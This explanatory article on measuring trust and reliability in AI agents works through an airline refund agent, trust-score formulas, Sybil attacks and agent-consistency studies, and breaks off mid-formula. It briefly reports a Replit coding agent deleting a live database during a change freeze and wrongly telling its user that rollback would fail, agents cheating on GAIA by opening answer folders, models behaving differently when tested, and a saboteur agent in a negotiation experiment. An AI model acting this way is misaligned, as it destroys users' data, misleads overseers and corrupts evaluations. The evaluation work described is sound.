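# Trust and reliability in autonomous software: how confidence in a system's actions is measured and justified

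## What accuracy leaves out, and what trust and reliability mean

Autonomous software acts with little or no human approval of each step. The main examples today are self-driving vehicles and AI agents. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model (a system trained on text to produce text) to choose and carry out actions for a task, such as calling tools or changing records. Anyone who lets such a system act needs some idea of how far to trust it and what would justify that trust. Engineers worked on these questions for telephone switches, aircraft and nuclear plants long before language models existed, and social scientists have studied why people depend on machines or refuse to. Developers of AI agents have mostly reported only accuracy, the share of test tasks on which a system succeeds.

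An airline might hand its refund requests to a software agent. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the booking, checks the case against the airline's refund policy, and either issues the refund or declines it. A request counts as a success if the customer gets the outcome the policy calls for. Salesforce (2025) announced that Air India was already using its Agentforce software for certain classes of refund cases and planned to extend it to other contact-centre work.

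### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose the airline tests two agents on the same hundred requests and each gets 60 right. The steady agent succeeds on the same 60 requests and fails on the same 40 every time the airline repeats the test. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of success on each attempt at any request. Two customers with identical claims would get different answers from the erratic agent 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), but never from the steady agent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast with an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two. They point out that a company that pays one customer and turns away another in the same circumstances risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit.

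Running the test once cannot distinguish the two agents, but a few repetitions can. Over five runs, the erratic agent has about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of getting a given request right every time and about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of getting it wrong every time. It therefore gives mixed results on roughly nine requests in ten, while the steady agent's result on each request never changes.

The difference matters most when the airline wants to use an agent despite its failures. Say the steady agent's 40 failures all involve tickets that customers bought through a travel agency. The airline can have staff handle those tickets, and the agent will do the other 60% of the work without mistakes. The same rule does almost nothing for the erratic agent, which would still get 24 of its remaining 60 requests wrong. No other rule based on the content of a request would do better, because the erratic agent's failures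 don't depend on content. The airline would have to check every case, so the agent would save it very little.

Rabanser and colleagues describe the manageable failures as a fixed and *identifiable* subset, and much of the argument depends on their being identifiable. If the steady agent's 40 failures had no recognizable feature in common, the airline would know which test requests fail but could not write a rule for tomorrow's requests. Steadiness makes a simple safeguard possible, but someone still has to work out which kinds of requests the agent fails on.

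Older work on fault tolerance suggests, however, that erratic failures can be easier to work around than consistent ones. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes solid faults, which engineers can trigger again at will, from elusive faults, which they cannot. Retrying on an identical copy of the system often gets past an elusive fault but is useless against a solid one, which calls for a second system of separate design. By analogy, the airline might run the erratic agent several times on each request and take the majority answer. At 60% accuracy, the majority of five runs is right only about 68% of the time, and reaching 98% takes about a hundred runs. The method also assumes that the runs fail independently and that none of them pays out money before the count. Retrying until the answer is right would take fewer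 runs, but it requires a check that can recognise a wrong answer, and such a check would already do most of the refund department's work.

The distinction between accuracy and reliability may fade as agents improve, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, as Rabanser and colleagues grant. The disagreement is over how close to perfect an agent has to be. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on the same research, puts the threshold for unattended work in high-stakes settings at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They chose that range by judgement and did not derive it, and a refund desk could probably accept lower accuracy. Still, at 99% accuracy, a desk handling 10,000 requests a month would give 100 customers the wrong outcome, and the airline would want to know whether they all had the same kind of ticket.

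### Failure, demand and reliability

Reliability engineers say a system has failed when its behavior departs from what it was supposed to do. Avizienis and colleagues stress that this can happen either because the system breaks its specification or because the specification misdescribes the job. If the agent's instructions omit the airline's bereavement fare, an agent that follows them exactly still fails the grieving customer, even though it passes every check against those instructions.

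They also distinguish the failure from the fault and the error that can lead to it. A fault is the underlying cause, such as an outdated line in the agent's copy of the policy. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to failure, such as a wrong "not eligible" mark in the case record. The failure occurs when the customer receives the denial. Many errors never cause a failure, because a later step overwrites them or the system never uses them.

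A demand is one occasion when someone or something calls on the system to act. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, use "run" for much the same thing, and they note that engineers can divide even continuously operating software, such as a telephone switch, into runs. For the refund agent, the natural demand is one request, from the customer's first message to the closing of the case. Choosing another unit, such as a single action, changes the failure rate. If a request takes ten actions and each has an independent 0.5% chance of making the request fail, about 5% of requests fail, so a failure rate means little unless its unit is stated.

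A system's operational profile describes which kinds of input it receives in actual use, and how often. The erratic agent has an advantage when this profile changes, because it scores about 60% every week. The steady agent scored 60% because 40% of the test requests involved agency tickets. In a week when a tour operator collapses and agency tickets make up 70% of requests, its accuracy drops to 30%. In a quiet week with only 10% agency tickets, it rises to 90%. Its accuracy therefore depends on the airline's customers as well as on the agent, and the airline cannot assume the figure will hold when the mix of customers changes.

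With these terms in place, reliability in the classical sense is the probability that a system operates without failure for a stated period, or a stated number of demands, under stated conditions. If each demand fails independently with probability *p*, the reliability over *n* demands is

R(*n*) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An agent with 99% accuracy has about a 37% chance of handling 100 requests without a failure. An agent with 60% accuracy has only a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of handling ten. That figure applies to both the erratic agent and the steady agent if requests arrive at random from the whole mix. But reliability is defined "under stated conditions", and the two agents differ when those conditions change. The airline's simple safeguard changes them by excluding agency tickets, which raises the steady agent's reliability over ten requests to 100% but leaves the erratic agent's at 0.6%.

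Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly, to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures. They do so partly because they doubt that today's agents have an operational profile fixed enough for the classical probability to apply. The two usages are easy to confuse, but a high score in the broader sense is not a probability.

Reliability is one of five attributes that Avizienis and colleagues list for dependability, which they define as the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". The examples in the right-hand column apply these attributes to the refund agent.

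| Attribute | Definition in Avizienis and colleagues | How a refund agent could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | It is offline on the night of a mass cancellation |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | It wrongly denies refunds in the middle of a working day |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment | It cancels the onward ticket of a passenger stranded abroad in a crisis |
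| Integrity | Absence of improper alterations to the system | It overwrites booking records that it had no business changing |
| Maintainability | Ability to undergo modification and repair | Staff cannot update its refund rules without breaking something else |

A system can do well on one row and badly on another. An agent that immediately declines every request is highly available but unreliable. An example of lost integrity is the incident Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025, in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a live business database during a freeze on changes and then wrongly told its user that a rollback would not work.

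Since every real system fails sometimes, Avizienis and colleagues add a second definition as a working test: a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Somebody has to decide what is acceptable, and the limit will be different for misdirected refunds than for deleted databases.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and trust scores

The first definition of dependability turns on the word "trusted", which different authors use for at least four different things.

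Trust, as used here, is a party's attitude of expecting a system to act as it should, when that party stands to lose if it does not. Trustworthiness is whatever property of the system would make that expectation correct. Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues make the same distinction in *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, placing trust in the person's mind and trustworthiness in the system. Reliance is the act of letting the system's actions take effect without checking them or arranging a fallback. A trust score is a number computed from evidence to represent how far a system deserves trust for a given kind of task.

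Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it can be depended on to do its intended job well, to avoid doing undesirable things, and to be used correctly by the people it is meant to work with. The last condition depends on those people as well as on the software. Tate's example is a car that drives itself for hours and then needs its bored driver to take decisive action at once. An airline's refund system would have the same flaw if it sent every large refund to a supervisor who sees three hundred approval screens a day and has stopped reading them.

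Researchers define trust in different ways. Avizienis and colleagues define it as "accepted dependence", which may be unthinking or even unwilling, and measure it by how little one party provides for the other's failures. This is closer to what the paragraphs above call reliance. *Trust equals less death* (Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, 2024), a study based on ten interviews with people in the British defence sector, describes competing traditions that treat trust as an attitude, a behaviour, or a process that people keep renewing. Keeping the four things distinct matters more than what they are called, because each can be present without the next.

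People can trust a system that is not trustworthy, and their trust can be reasonable given what they could know. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died booked full-price flights because of an incorrect message from the airline's chatbot that customers could claim the bereavement fare after travelling. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found the passenger's reliance on the chatbot reasonable and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

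A system can also be trustworthy while nobody relies on it. One of Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard's interviewees said that a person can distrust a system and still acknowledge that it is trustworthy. At the airline, an example would be a refund agent that gets every case right while the staff, who can't know that, redo each one by hand. Tate compares the situation with early civil engineering, when building a bridge was often easier than establishing how much weight it would bear.

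People can also rely on a system without rating it as trustworthy. Another interviewee, who had spent 23 years in the air force, described trusting equipment because the chain of command said to. A passenger at midnight with no human to call is in much the same position, using the agent because there is no alternative.

A trust score can exist without trust, or without anything to back it up. Clerks who remember one bad week may keep rechecking an agent whose dashboard shows 0.90, and they might be right to. If the airline computed that score for the steady agent during quiet weeks, the score describes those weeks accurately but doesn't show how the agent will perform in the week the tour operator collapses.

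### Two senses of confidence

"Confidence" is also ambiguous, and both of its meanings are expressed as percentages. Confidence in an action is the estimated probability that a particular action or task will succeed, such as an agent's estimate that a single refund has a 95% chance of being correct. Confidence in a claim is the degree of support for a general statement about the system, such as "it fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand".

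Testers can be highly confident in an estimate of how often software fails even when it fails too often to release, as an example from Musa and Ackerman shows. Testers ran a piece of software for 11.03 hours of processor time, saw 98 failures, and corrected the underlying faults as they went. From the pattern of failures and a statistical model of how corrections reduce them, they could be 95% certain that the software now failed no more than 1.467 times per hour of processor time. The best single estimate was about 0.85 failures per hour, far above the release target of 0.05. The 95% measured the strength of the evidence, given the model, and not how often the software worked.

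The reverse situation is probably more common with AI agents. Suppose an airline's new refund agent has handled ten requests, attached 95% confidence to each, and got all ten right. The airline still has very little evidence about the agent's failure rate, because an agent that fails on one request in four would get ten in a row right about 6% of the time. The 95% figures are the agent's own output, and the airline would need a record of outcomes to learn whether such figures predict how often it is right.

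More data about the erratic agent improves confidence in its estimated failure rate, but not confidence that its next refund will succeed. After 10,000 requests and 4,000 failures, the airline could be 95% confident that the agent's true failure rate lies within about one percentage point of 40%. The best estimate of the next refund's chance of success would still be 60%.

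## Computing a trust score from past behaviour and reports

An airline could compute a simple trust score for its refund agent as the fraction of logged outcomes that were good. Researchers also want a score to show how much evidence supports it and to respond when the agent's behaviour changes, and they often want to include reports from other people who have used the agent. Much of this work began with online markets and with software agents that had to choose partners among strangers, well before anyone built agents on language models.

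### From a probability to a decision

In 1988, the sociologist Diego Gambetta gave an influential definition of trust as a probability. To trust someone, in this view, is to think it likely enough that they will do something beneficial, or at least harmless, that you would consider cooperating with them. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) quote the definition to attack it in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, but a program can use two things in it, a probability and a level that counts as "enough".

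In his 1994 doctoral thesis, Stephen Marsh turned both into formulas for artificial agents that must decide whether to cooperate. He distinguished an agent's basic trust (its general disposition to trust) from its general trust in a particular partner and its situational trust in that partner for a particular task. Each ranges from −1 (complete distrust) up to but not including +1. Marsh excluded +1 because it would represent blind trust, which involves no weighing of evidence and so, in his terms, is not trust.

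The formula for situational trust is

situational trust = *U* × *I* × *T*,

where *U* is the utility the agent expects from the situation, *I* is the situation's importance to it, and *T* is its estimate of general trust in the partner. The agent cooperates if the result exceeds a cooperation threshold:

threshold = *I* × perceived risk / (perceived competence + *T*).

Suppose the airline is deciding whether to give its refund agent a new kind of claim. It puts the utility at 0.8, the importance at 0.5 and its general trust in the agent at 0.75, which multiply to give a situational trust of 0.3. With a perceived risk of 0.4 and a perceived competence of 0.8, the threshold is about 0.13. Situational trust is above the threshold, so the airline gives the agent the work.

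Importance has no effect on that decision, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison. It does matter in a version Marsh offered for urgent jobs, where it lowers the threshold. Negative numbers cause a more serious problem. If the airline expects to lose from a deal (a utility of −0.5) with an agent it distrusts (−0.5), the product is positive, which indicates trust. Marsh pointed out this and several other odd results, and hoped that others would correct and extend the formulas.

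In practice, the bigger problem is obtaining the inputs. Marsh suggested taking *T* from past dealings, with an optimist using the highest value on record, a pessimist the lowest and a realist the average. The thesis gives much less guidance on measuring risk or competence.

### Trust as a set of beliefs

Castelfranchi and Falcone object that a probability alone does not show what the decision depends on. In their account, trust consists of beliefs about the other party, including that it is competent to do the task, is willing to do it, and will persist. They still allow a degree of trust between 0 and 1, but calculate it by multiplying the strengths of separate beliefs about opportunity, ability and actual performance.

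Separating an agent's own reliability from the conditions it depends on matters when two agents have the same probability of success for different reasons. One refund agent might apply the policy correctly 90% of the time but find the booking system available only 80% of the time. Another might always have the booking system but apply the policy correctly only 72% of the time. Both settle 72% of requests correctly, but fixing the booking system would help only the first agent, raising its rate to 90%. Castelfranchi and Falcone note that people may rely on one such agent and refuse the other even though the overall risk is the same.

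They agree with the economist Oliver Williamson that the word "trust" would be redundant if it meant only a subjective probability. Their formula also assumes that the separate beliefs are independent, and it needs a source for each number. The paper considers only trustees with their own goals and beliefs, so it is not obvious how much of its account applies to software. But the distinction between ability and willingness has a practical counterpart in language models that recognise tests and behave differently in them.

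An overall probability helps a lot in deciding whether to hand over the next request, but the airline needs the components to decide what to repair or whether the old record still applies after a change. However, a log of outcomes usually contains only successes and failures, and the most widely used trust scores start from those.

### The beta score and the subjective opinion

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) presents a score designed for online markets, where strangers trade and going to court may cost more than the goods. The score depends only on the number of good outcomes, *r*, and the number of bad ones, *s*.

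Let *p* be the agent's unknown long-run rate of success, and suppose that before any evidence arrives every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If *p* stays fixed and outcomes are independent, the probability of seeing *r* good and *s* bad outcomes in a particular order is *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ˢ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of each value of *p*, given the record, is proportional to that same expression. This is a beta distribution with parameters *r* + 1 and *s* + 1, and its mean is

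expected value = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

The effect is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the log, so an agent with no record scores 0.5.

The expected value alone does not show how much evidence produced it. A subjective opinion does, by splitting the judgement into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, use this rule to compute one:

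*b* = *r* / total, *d* = *s* / total, *u* = *W* / total,

where the total is *r* + *s* + *W*. The prior weight *W* sets how many outcomes the starting assumption counts for. The three parts sum to one. To get a single probability, the user adds a share of the uncertainty to the belief, giving *b* + *a* × *u*, where the base rate *a* is the assumed probability of success without evidence. With *W* = 2 and *a* = 0.5, this equals the beta mean.

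For 8 good and 2 bad outcomes, belief is 8/12, disbelief and uncertainty are 2/12 each, and the expected value is 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.167 = 0.75. The table compares this record with no record and with a record a hundred times longer. The last column gives the range that contains the true success rate with 95% probability, if the assumptions hold.

| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value | 95% range |
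|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 2.5% to 97.5% |
| 8 good, 2 bad | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.750 | 48% to 94% |
| 800 good, 200 bad | 0.798 | 0.200 | 0.002 | 0.799 | 77% to 82% |

The extra 990 outcomes raise the expected value by only 0.05 but reduce uncertainty almost to zero. With so many outcomes, the base rate also has almost no effect. If 90% of requests to the supplier's earlier agents went well, the airline might set *a* to 0.9, which raises the score for the short record from 0.75 to 0.82 but leaves the score for the long one at about 0.80.

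Uncertainty in this sense measures only how little evidence there is. The steady and erratic agents in the airline's test each have 60 successes and 40 failures, so they get the same opinion (0.588, 0.392, 0.020) and the same expected value of 0.598. Further testing on the same mix of requests would not distinguish them, because the formula uses only the totals.

An opinion is also about a particular statement, and readers can easily lose track of which one. Engineers use subjective opinions in safety arguments, where the statement may concern a whole system. Ouattara and colleagues attach them to the inputs, parameters and outputs of a neural network. They warn that their opinion on an output concerns whether the data and parameters behind it are reliable, not the probability that the output is correct.

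### Old evidence, shared evidence and second-hand reports

Jøsang and Ismail give older evidence less weight because behaviour can change. For each new outcome, the system multiplies the existing *r* and *s* by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, then adds the new outcome at full weight. Suppose an agent has 25 good outcomes followed by 25 bad ones. With a factor of 1, which keeps all evidence at full weight, its score falls to 0.5 only at the fiftieth outcome. With a factor of 0.9, the score drops below 0.5 after seven failures and ends at 0.14.

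Discounting older outcomes permanently limits how much evidence a score can reflect. With a factor of 0.9, the total weight of the evidence never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten outcomes. An agent that has handled 10,000 requests without one failure can score no higher than 11/12, about 0.92, and its uncertainty never falls below 0.167, the value for ten undiscounted outcomes.

Combining the experience of several observers is called fusion. If the observers are independent, the system adds their counts. If one office saw 8 good and 2 bad outcomes and another saw 12 good and 3 bad, the total is 20 good and 5 bad, which gives an expected value of 0.78 and an uncertainty of 0.074. If the second office had only copied the first office's log, adding the counts would cut uncertainty from 0.167 to 0.091 without any new evidence. Subjective logic, a system of rules for calculating with opinions, therefore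 has other versions of fusion for correlated sources, including one that averages. Ouattara and colleagues use averaging inside their network because adding up the evidence at every layer would push wide layers towards near-certainty.

Second-hand reports need discounting, because the person who passes on an opinion may be unreliable. Suppose the airline's opinion of a consultant as a source is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the consultant's opinion of a refund agent is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). Jøsang and Ismail's rule multiplies the consultant's belief and disbelief by the airline's belief in the consultant, and moves everything else into uncertainty:

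- belief: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- disbelief: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04
- uncertainty: 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24

The expected value falls only from 0.925 to 0.84, but most of the evidence is lost. With *W* = 2, the consultant's opinion corresponds to 36 good outcomes and 2 bad ones, and the discounted opinion to 6 good outcomes and a third of a bad one. Passing the discounted opinion through another equally trusted intermediary would raise its uncertainty to 0.392.

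Under this rule, distrust of a source adds to uncertainty about the agent, never to disbelief, so praise from a known liar counts neither for nor against the agent. The 2002 design is weaker where it discounts each participant's feedback according to that participant's own reputation in the market, because an honest seller can be a careless reviewer.

### EigenTrust

Discounting gives each observer a separate answer, which depends on whom that observer trusts. EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003, gives each participant one score for the whole network. They built it for file-sharing networks, where some users (peers) passed off fake or infected files as genuine. It works as follows:

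1. Each peer subtracts the number of bad downloads it has had from another peer from the number of good ones, and replaces any negative result with zero.
2. It divides these ratings by their sum, so that the ratings it gives add up to one.
3. To judge a peer it has never dealt with, it asks the peers it knows and weights each answer by its own rating of whoever gave it.
4. It repeats the process through friends of friends, and so on. In a suitably connected network, the results settle on the same list of scores wherever the process starts.

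In mathematical terms, the final list is the principal left eigenvector of the matrix of ratings, hence the name.

In a network of three peers, A gives 0.75 of its trust to B and 0.25 to C, B gives half to A and half to C, and C gives all of its trust to B. If each peer starts with a score of ⅓ and passes it on in these proportions, after one round B has ⅓ × 0.75 + ⅓ × 1 = 0.58, C has 0.25 and A has 0.17. After more rounds the scores settle at about 0.47 for B, 0.29 for C and 0.24 for A.

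These scores are shares of a fixed total, so B's 0.47 does not mean that 47% of its files are genuine, and it would tend to fall as more peers joined. EigenTrust also discards the amount of evidence when it normalises the ratings, so net ratings of 6 and 2 produce the same 0.75 and 0.25 as net ratings of 600 and 200. The method can help a user choose among the available peers, but it cannot show whether any of them is good enough.

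### How the assumptions break

The beta model assumes that each party's probability of success never changes (ElSalamouny, 2009). An update to an agent's language model can suddenly break that assumption. Suppose the refund agent has its 800 successes and 200 failures when the supplier installs a new model that gets only half of requests right. After another 100 requests, the score without forgetting is still 0.77. A forgetting factor of 0.9 would reveal the drop much sooner, but the score would stay noisy permanently. The airline could instead start a new record at each update and use the old score as the base rate, but it would have to know about the update. A change in the mix of requests can also change the success rate, even when the software stays the same.

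Outcomes may also depend on one another. Ten runs of the steady agent on one request give ten identical results, which the formula would count as ten pieces of evidence. Counting each distinct request once fixes that error, but it does not account for failures that occur together, as when a tour operator collapses and hundreds of customers with agency tickets write in during the same week. Two agents built on the same language model may also share weaknesses, so good reports about both may be weaker evidence than they seem.

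Even people can't be assumed to report honestly. Yu and Singh (2002), in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, cite research on eBay in which ratings were almost always positive and the ratings that buyers and sellers gave each other were highly correlated, which suggests that users returned favours and retaliated against complaints. Song and Barber (2026), in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks*, list fake reviews and collusion among the weaknesses of reputation scores. One defence they describe gives less weight to users whose ratings often differ from everyone else's. That should work against a few liars, but not once liars outnumber honest users. It could also suppress accurate complaints. In a quiet week, the steady agent fails only the 10% of customers with agency tickets, and this defence would tend to treat those customers as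 unreliable.

All these scores attach to an identity, and software can change identities easily. An agent with 3 good outcomes and 7 bad ones scores 0.33, but if its owner registers it again under a new name, it scores 0.5. A lower base rate for newcomers removes this gain but also lowers the starting score of every honest newcomer.

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities and uses them to praise itself. A hundred fake positive reports would lift the same agent from 0.33 to 0.93. Discounting helps at first, since reports from identities with no record carry no weight, but the fake identities can rate one another until they have records. EigenTrust limits how much trust any one peer can give out, but a ring of peers that rate only each other would still keep any trust that flowed into it. EigenTrust therefore returns a fixed share of trust in every round to a few peers chosen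 in advance as trustworthy, so its protection depends largely on choosing those peers well. Jøsang and Ismail leave the identity problem to an outside mechanism, which they assume authenticates everyone and prevents changes of identity.

A party can also earn a good score honestly and then use it to cheat. Jøsang and Ismail describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales, so their ratings did not indicate any risk. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through.

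Jøsang and Ismail's system can weight feedback by the value of the transaction. A seller with 50 honest sales of $20 each has an unweighted score of 0.98. If $10,000 of sales counts as one full outcome, those 50 sales add up to a tenth of an outcome and the score falls to 0.52, which would show a buyer considering an expensive painting that the seller has almost no relevant record. A patient fraudster could still raise the score by making larger honest sales or staging large sales to an accomplice. Weighting would also make it very hard for honest sellers of cheap goods to build a reputation.

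Each of these defences adds settings that someone has to choose and explain. In *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter of a later textbook, Marsh complains that trust models built to handle attacks have become indecipherable to anyone without a PhD in maths. An airline manager who doesn't understand how a score works will find it harder to notice when it no longer applies.

### Trust scores among negotiating agents

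Even an accurate trust score is useful only if someone acts on it sensibly. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language-model agents. Five agents, playing parties such as a drone company and a city transport department, negotiated over a project with five issues, each with four options. A deal needed four of the five votes, and the proposer counted as voting in favour. One agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. Each game had at least one deal that all four honest agents could profitably accept, so they never needed the saboteur's vote.

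The same five agents played 20 games of up to 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated the series ten times for each condition. After each game the agents rated one another, and only the ratings carried over to the next. In the version based on the beta system, the language model counted each counterpart's good and bad actions, and a fixed formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9 turned the counts into scores. In the other versions, the model either filled in a set rubric or judged trust by its own criteria.

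Sarker and colleagues focused on two models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast, and counted a detection when an honest agent trusted the saboteur less than every other counterpart. In the main setting, with two hard bargainers among the four honest agents, beta scores identified the saboteur in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments. Gemini did better with its own criteria (about 98%) and Grok with the rubric (95.5% to 97.4%), but each did much worse with the method that suited the other, so the beta score was the safest choice.

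The saboteur's beta score nevertheless stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to a stranger's starting score, while honest agents reached 0.75 to 0.80. The agents reported far less bad behaviour by the saboteur than good behaviour by the others. Ranking the partners exposed the saboteur, but a cutoff of 0.4 would have let it in.

Detection alone did not produce more deals. The table shows Grok's results with beta scores in a second setting, which had one hard bargainer. "Advice" means instructions on how to use trust scores when proposing and voting.

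| What the honest agents had | Games ending in agreement |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Beta scores without advice | 35.5% |
| Beta scores formed without advice, then used with it | 66.0% |
| Beta scores formed and used with advice | 68.5% |
| Every score fixed at 0.5, with advice | 49.0% |
| Random scores, with advice | 55.5% |

Advice raised agreement by 30.5 percentage points when the scores stayed the same. The last two rows suggest that advice helps much less without informative scores, and neither row differs significantly from the first. Gemini generally identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok but gained less from it, at most 16 points in the second setting and nothing significant in the main one. Many games failed narrowly because the saboteur and one hard bargainer both rejected an acceptable deal. That bargainer had usually identified the saboteur but almost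 never recognised that its own vote was now decisive.

The conditions were favourable for trust scores. Identities never changed, the agents judged from a complete public transcript rather than rumour, and there was only one saboteur. The saboteur also did not spend ten games building a reputation before obstructing.

### How a trust score relates to reliability

If each demand succeeds independently with the same probability, the expected value of the beta score is a valid estimate of that probability, which is 1 − *p* in the reliability formula. In that case, trust researchers and reliability engineers are applying the same statistics to the same log.

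Even in that case, the score alone is not enough to calculate reliability over many requests. An agent with 8 successes and 2 failures has about a 12.4% chance of getting its next ten requests all right, averaged over the success rates it might have. An agent with 800 successes and 200 failures has a higher score but only about a 10.8% chance. The first agent's chance is better because its short record leaves open a success rate of 95%, at which ten successes in a row would be likely, while the longer record nearly rules that rate out. Raising each score to the tenth power gives 5.6% and 10.7%, which ranks the agents in the wrong order. The full opinion, which includes the uncertainty and base rate, has the information needed for the correct calculation.

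A reliability estimate comes with a definition of failure, a unit of demand and a statement of the conditions of use. Trust scores often lack all three. A log may mix $20 refunds with $2,000 ones, and ratings from customers who wanted the correct outcome with ratings from customers who wanted a fast reply. EigenTrust scores do not estimate a success rate. When raters gain or lose by the result, the score reflects how they report as well as how the agent behaves, and collecting more of the same reports will not separate the two.

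## Consistency, robustness and the severity of failures

Repeated runs can distinguish the steady refund agent from the erratic one, which trust scores computed from totals cannot do. Rabanser and colleagues based their study of AI agents on such runs. They also changed the test conditions to see how far performance would fall, and graded the severity of the agents' rule violations.

### Repeated runs of the same task

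The researchers, all at Princeton University, tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies released these models over roughly 24 months, from Claude 3 Haiku in March 2024 to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks):

- GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, which may require browsing the web, running code or reading a spreadsheet. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the stored answer.
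- τ-bench simulates customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. The researchers used 26 airline tasks whose answer keys others had verified.

Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then gave each agent five rewordings of every task, made some of its tool calls fail, and changed the format of the data it received. A separate language model, GPT-4o, checked the records of the agents' actions for broken rules.

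An agent built on a language model can give different results on identical inputs because the model usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The researchers set it to zero wherever the supplier allowed, but small rounding differences in the hardware and changes in server load can still alter a word, and one altered word can change the agent's later actions. Developers who use a higher temperature to get better answers may see less consistency than the study found.

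The agents also had ways to cheat on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's results, describes three that the researchers closed for the final version. The agent could open a folder containing the correct answer, it could see the benchmark's name in file paths, and in many cases it went directly to a website that hosts the answers. Such leaks could distort consistency as well as accuracy, since an agent that always looks up the answer will be consistently right.

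### Outcome consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. If *p̂* is the share of an agent's runs at one task that succeed, the score is the average of (2*p̂* − 1)² over all *T* tasks:

*C*(outcome) = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*p̂* − 1)².

A task contributes 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. The steady agent scores 1.0. The erratic agent succeeds 60% of the time on every request, so with enough runs it scores (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04.

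Two other measures use the same repeated runs. Pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, and pass^5 is the chance that all five do.

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | At least one of five succeeds | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Erratic | 60% | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Always fails | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The erratic agent does much better on the first of these measures and much worse on the second. Which measure matters depends on whether there is a way to identify the successful attempt. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can let an agent try five times and keep the version that passes. An airline can't do this with refunds, so the last column is closer to what its customers experience.

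The bottom row shows why outcome consistency can be misleading on its own, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on the Princeton tracker gets only 16.7% of tasks right but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents.

Scores for the 15 agents range from 0.55 to 0.87. These are slightly too high, because five runs often agree by luck. After five runs, the erratic agent would average about 0.23 instead of 0.04, and an agent that flipped a coin on every task would average 0.20. The chance that two attempts at the same task end differently is easier to interpret. With five runs, it is 0.625 × (1 − *C*), or about 8% for the most consistent agent on the tracker, 28% for the least consistent, and 48% for the erratic refund agent. Real agents therefore fall between the steady agent and the erratic one, and the best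 are much closer to the steady one.

Outcome consistency depends partly on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. Suppose an agent has the same chance of success on every task. After five runs of each task, it would score about 0.20 for consistency if that chance is 50%, and 0.49 if it is 80%. An agent that becomes more accurate will therefore tend to become more consistent for purely arithmetical reasons. The four most accurate agents on the tracker also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, 0.81 to 0.87, though all four scores are well above what the arithmetic alone would produce.

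An earlier preprint used a faulty formula for consistency. It compared the variation among an agent's runs with the largest variation possible at that success rate, but a correction for small samples inflated the measured variation by a quarter. Unless all five runs agreed, the result was negative and the software replaced it with zero. An agent that succeeded at a task in four of five runs therefore scored 0 on that task, while the corrected formula gives 0.36. Four readers outside the team independently found the mistake. It matters when comparing older published scores with current ones, because the old formula in effect counted only tasks on which all runs agreed.

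Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

### Paths and costs

Two runs can reach the same result by different routes. The customer may not mind, but the variation makes an agent harder to audit, and a new route can fail in new ways. The study therefore measures the similarity of the agents' actions in two ways.

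The first compares how often each kind of action occurs. For two runs with action frequencies *P* and *Q*, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*),

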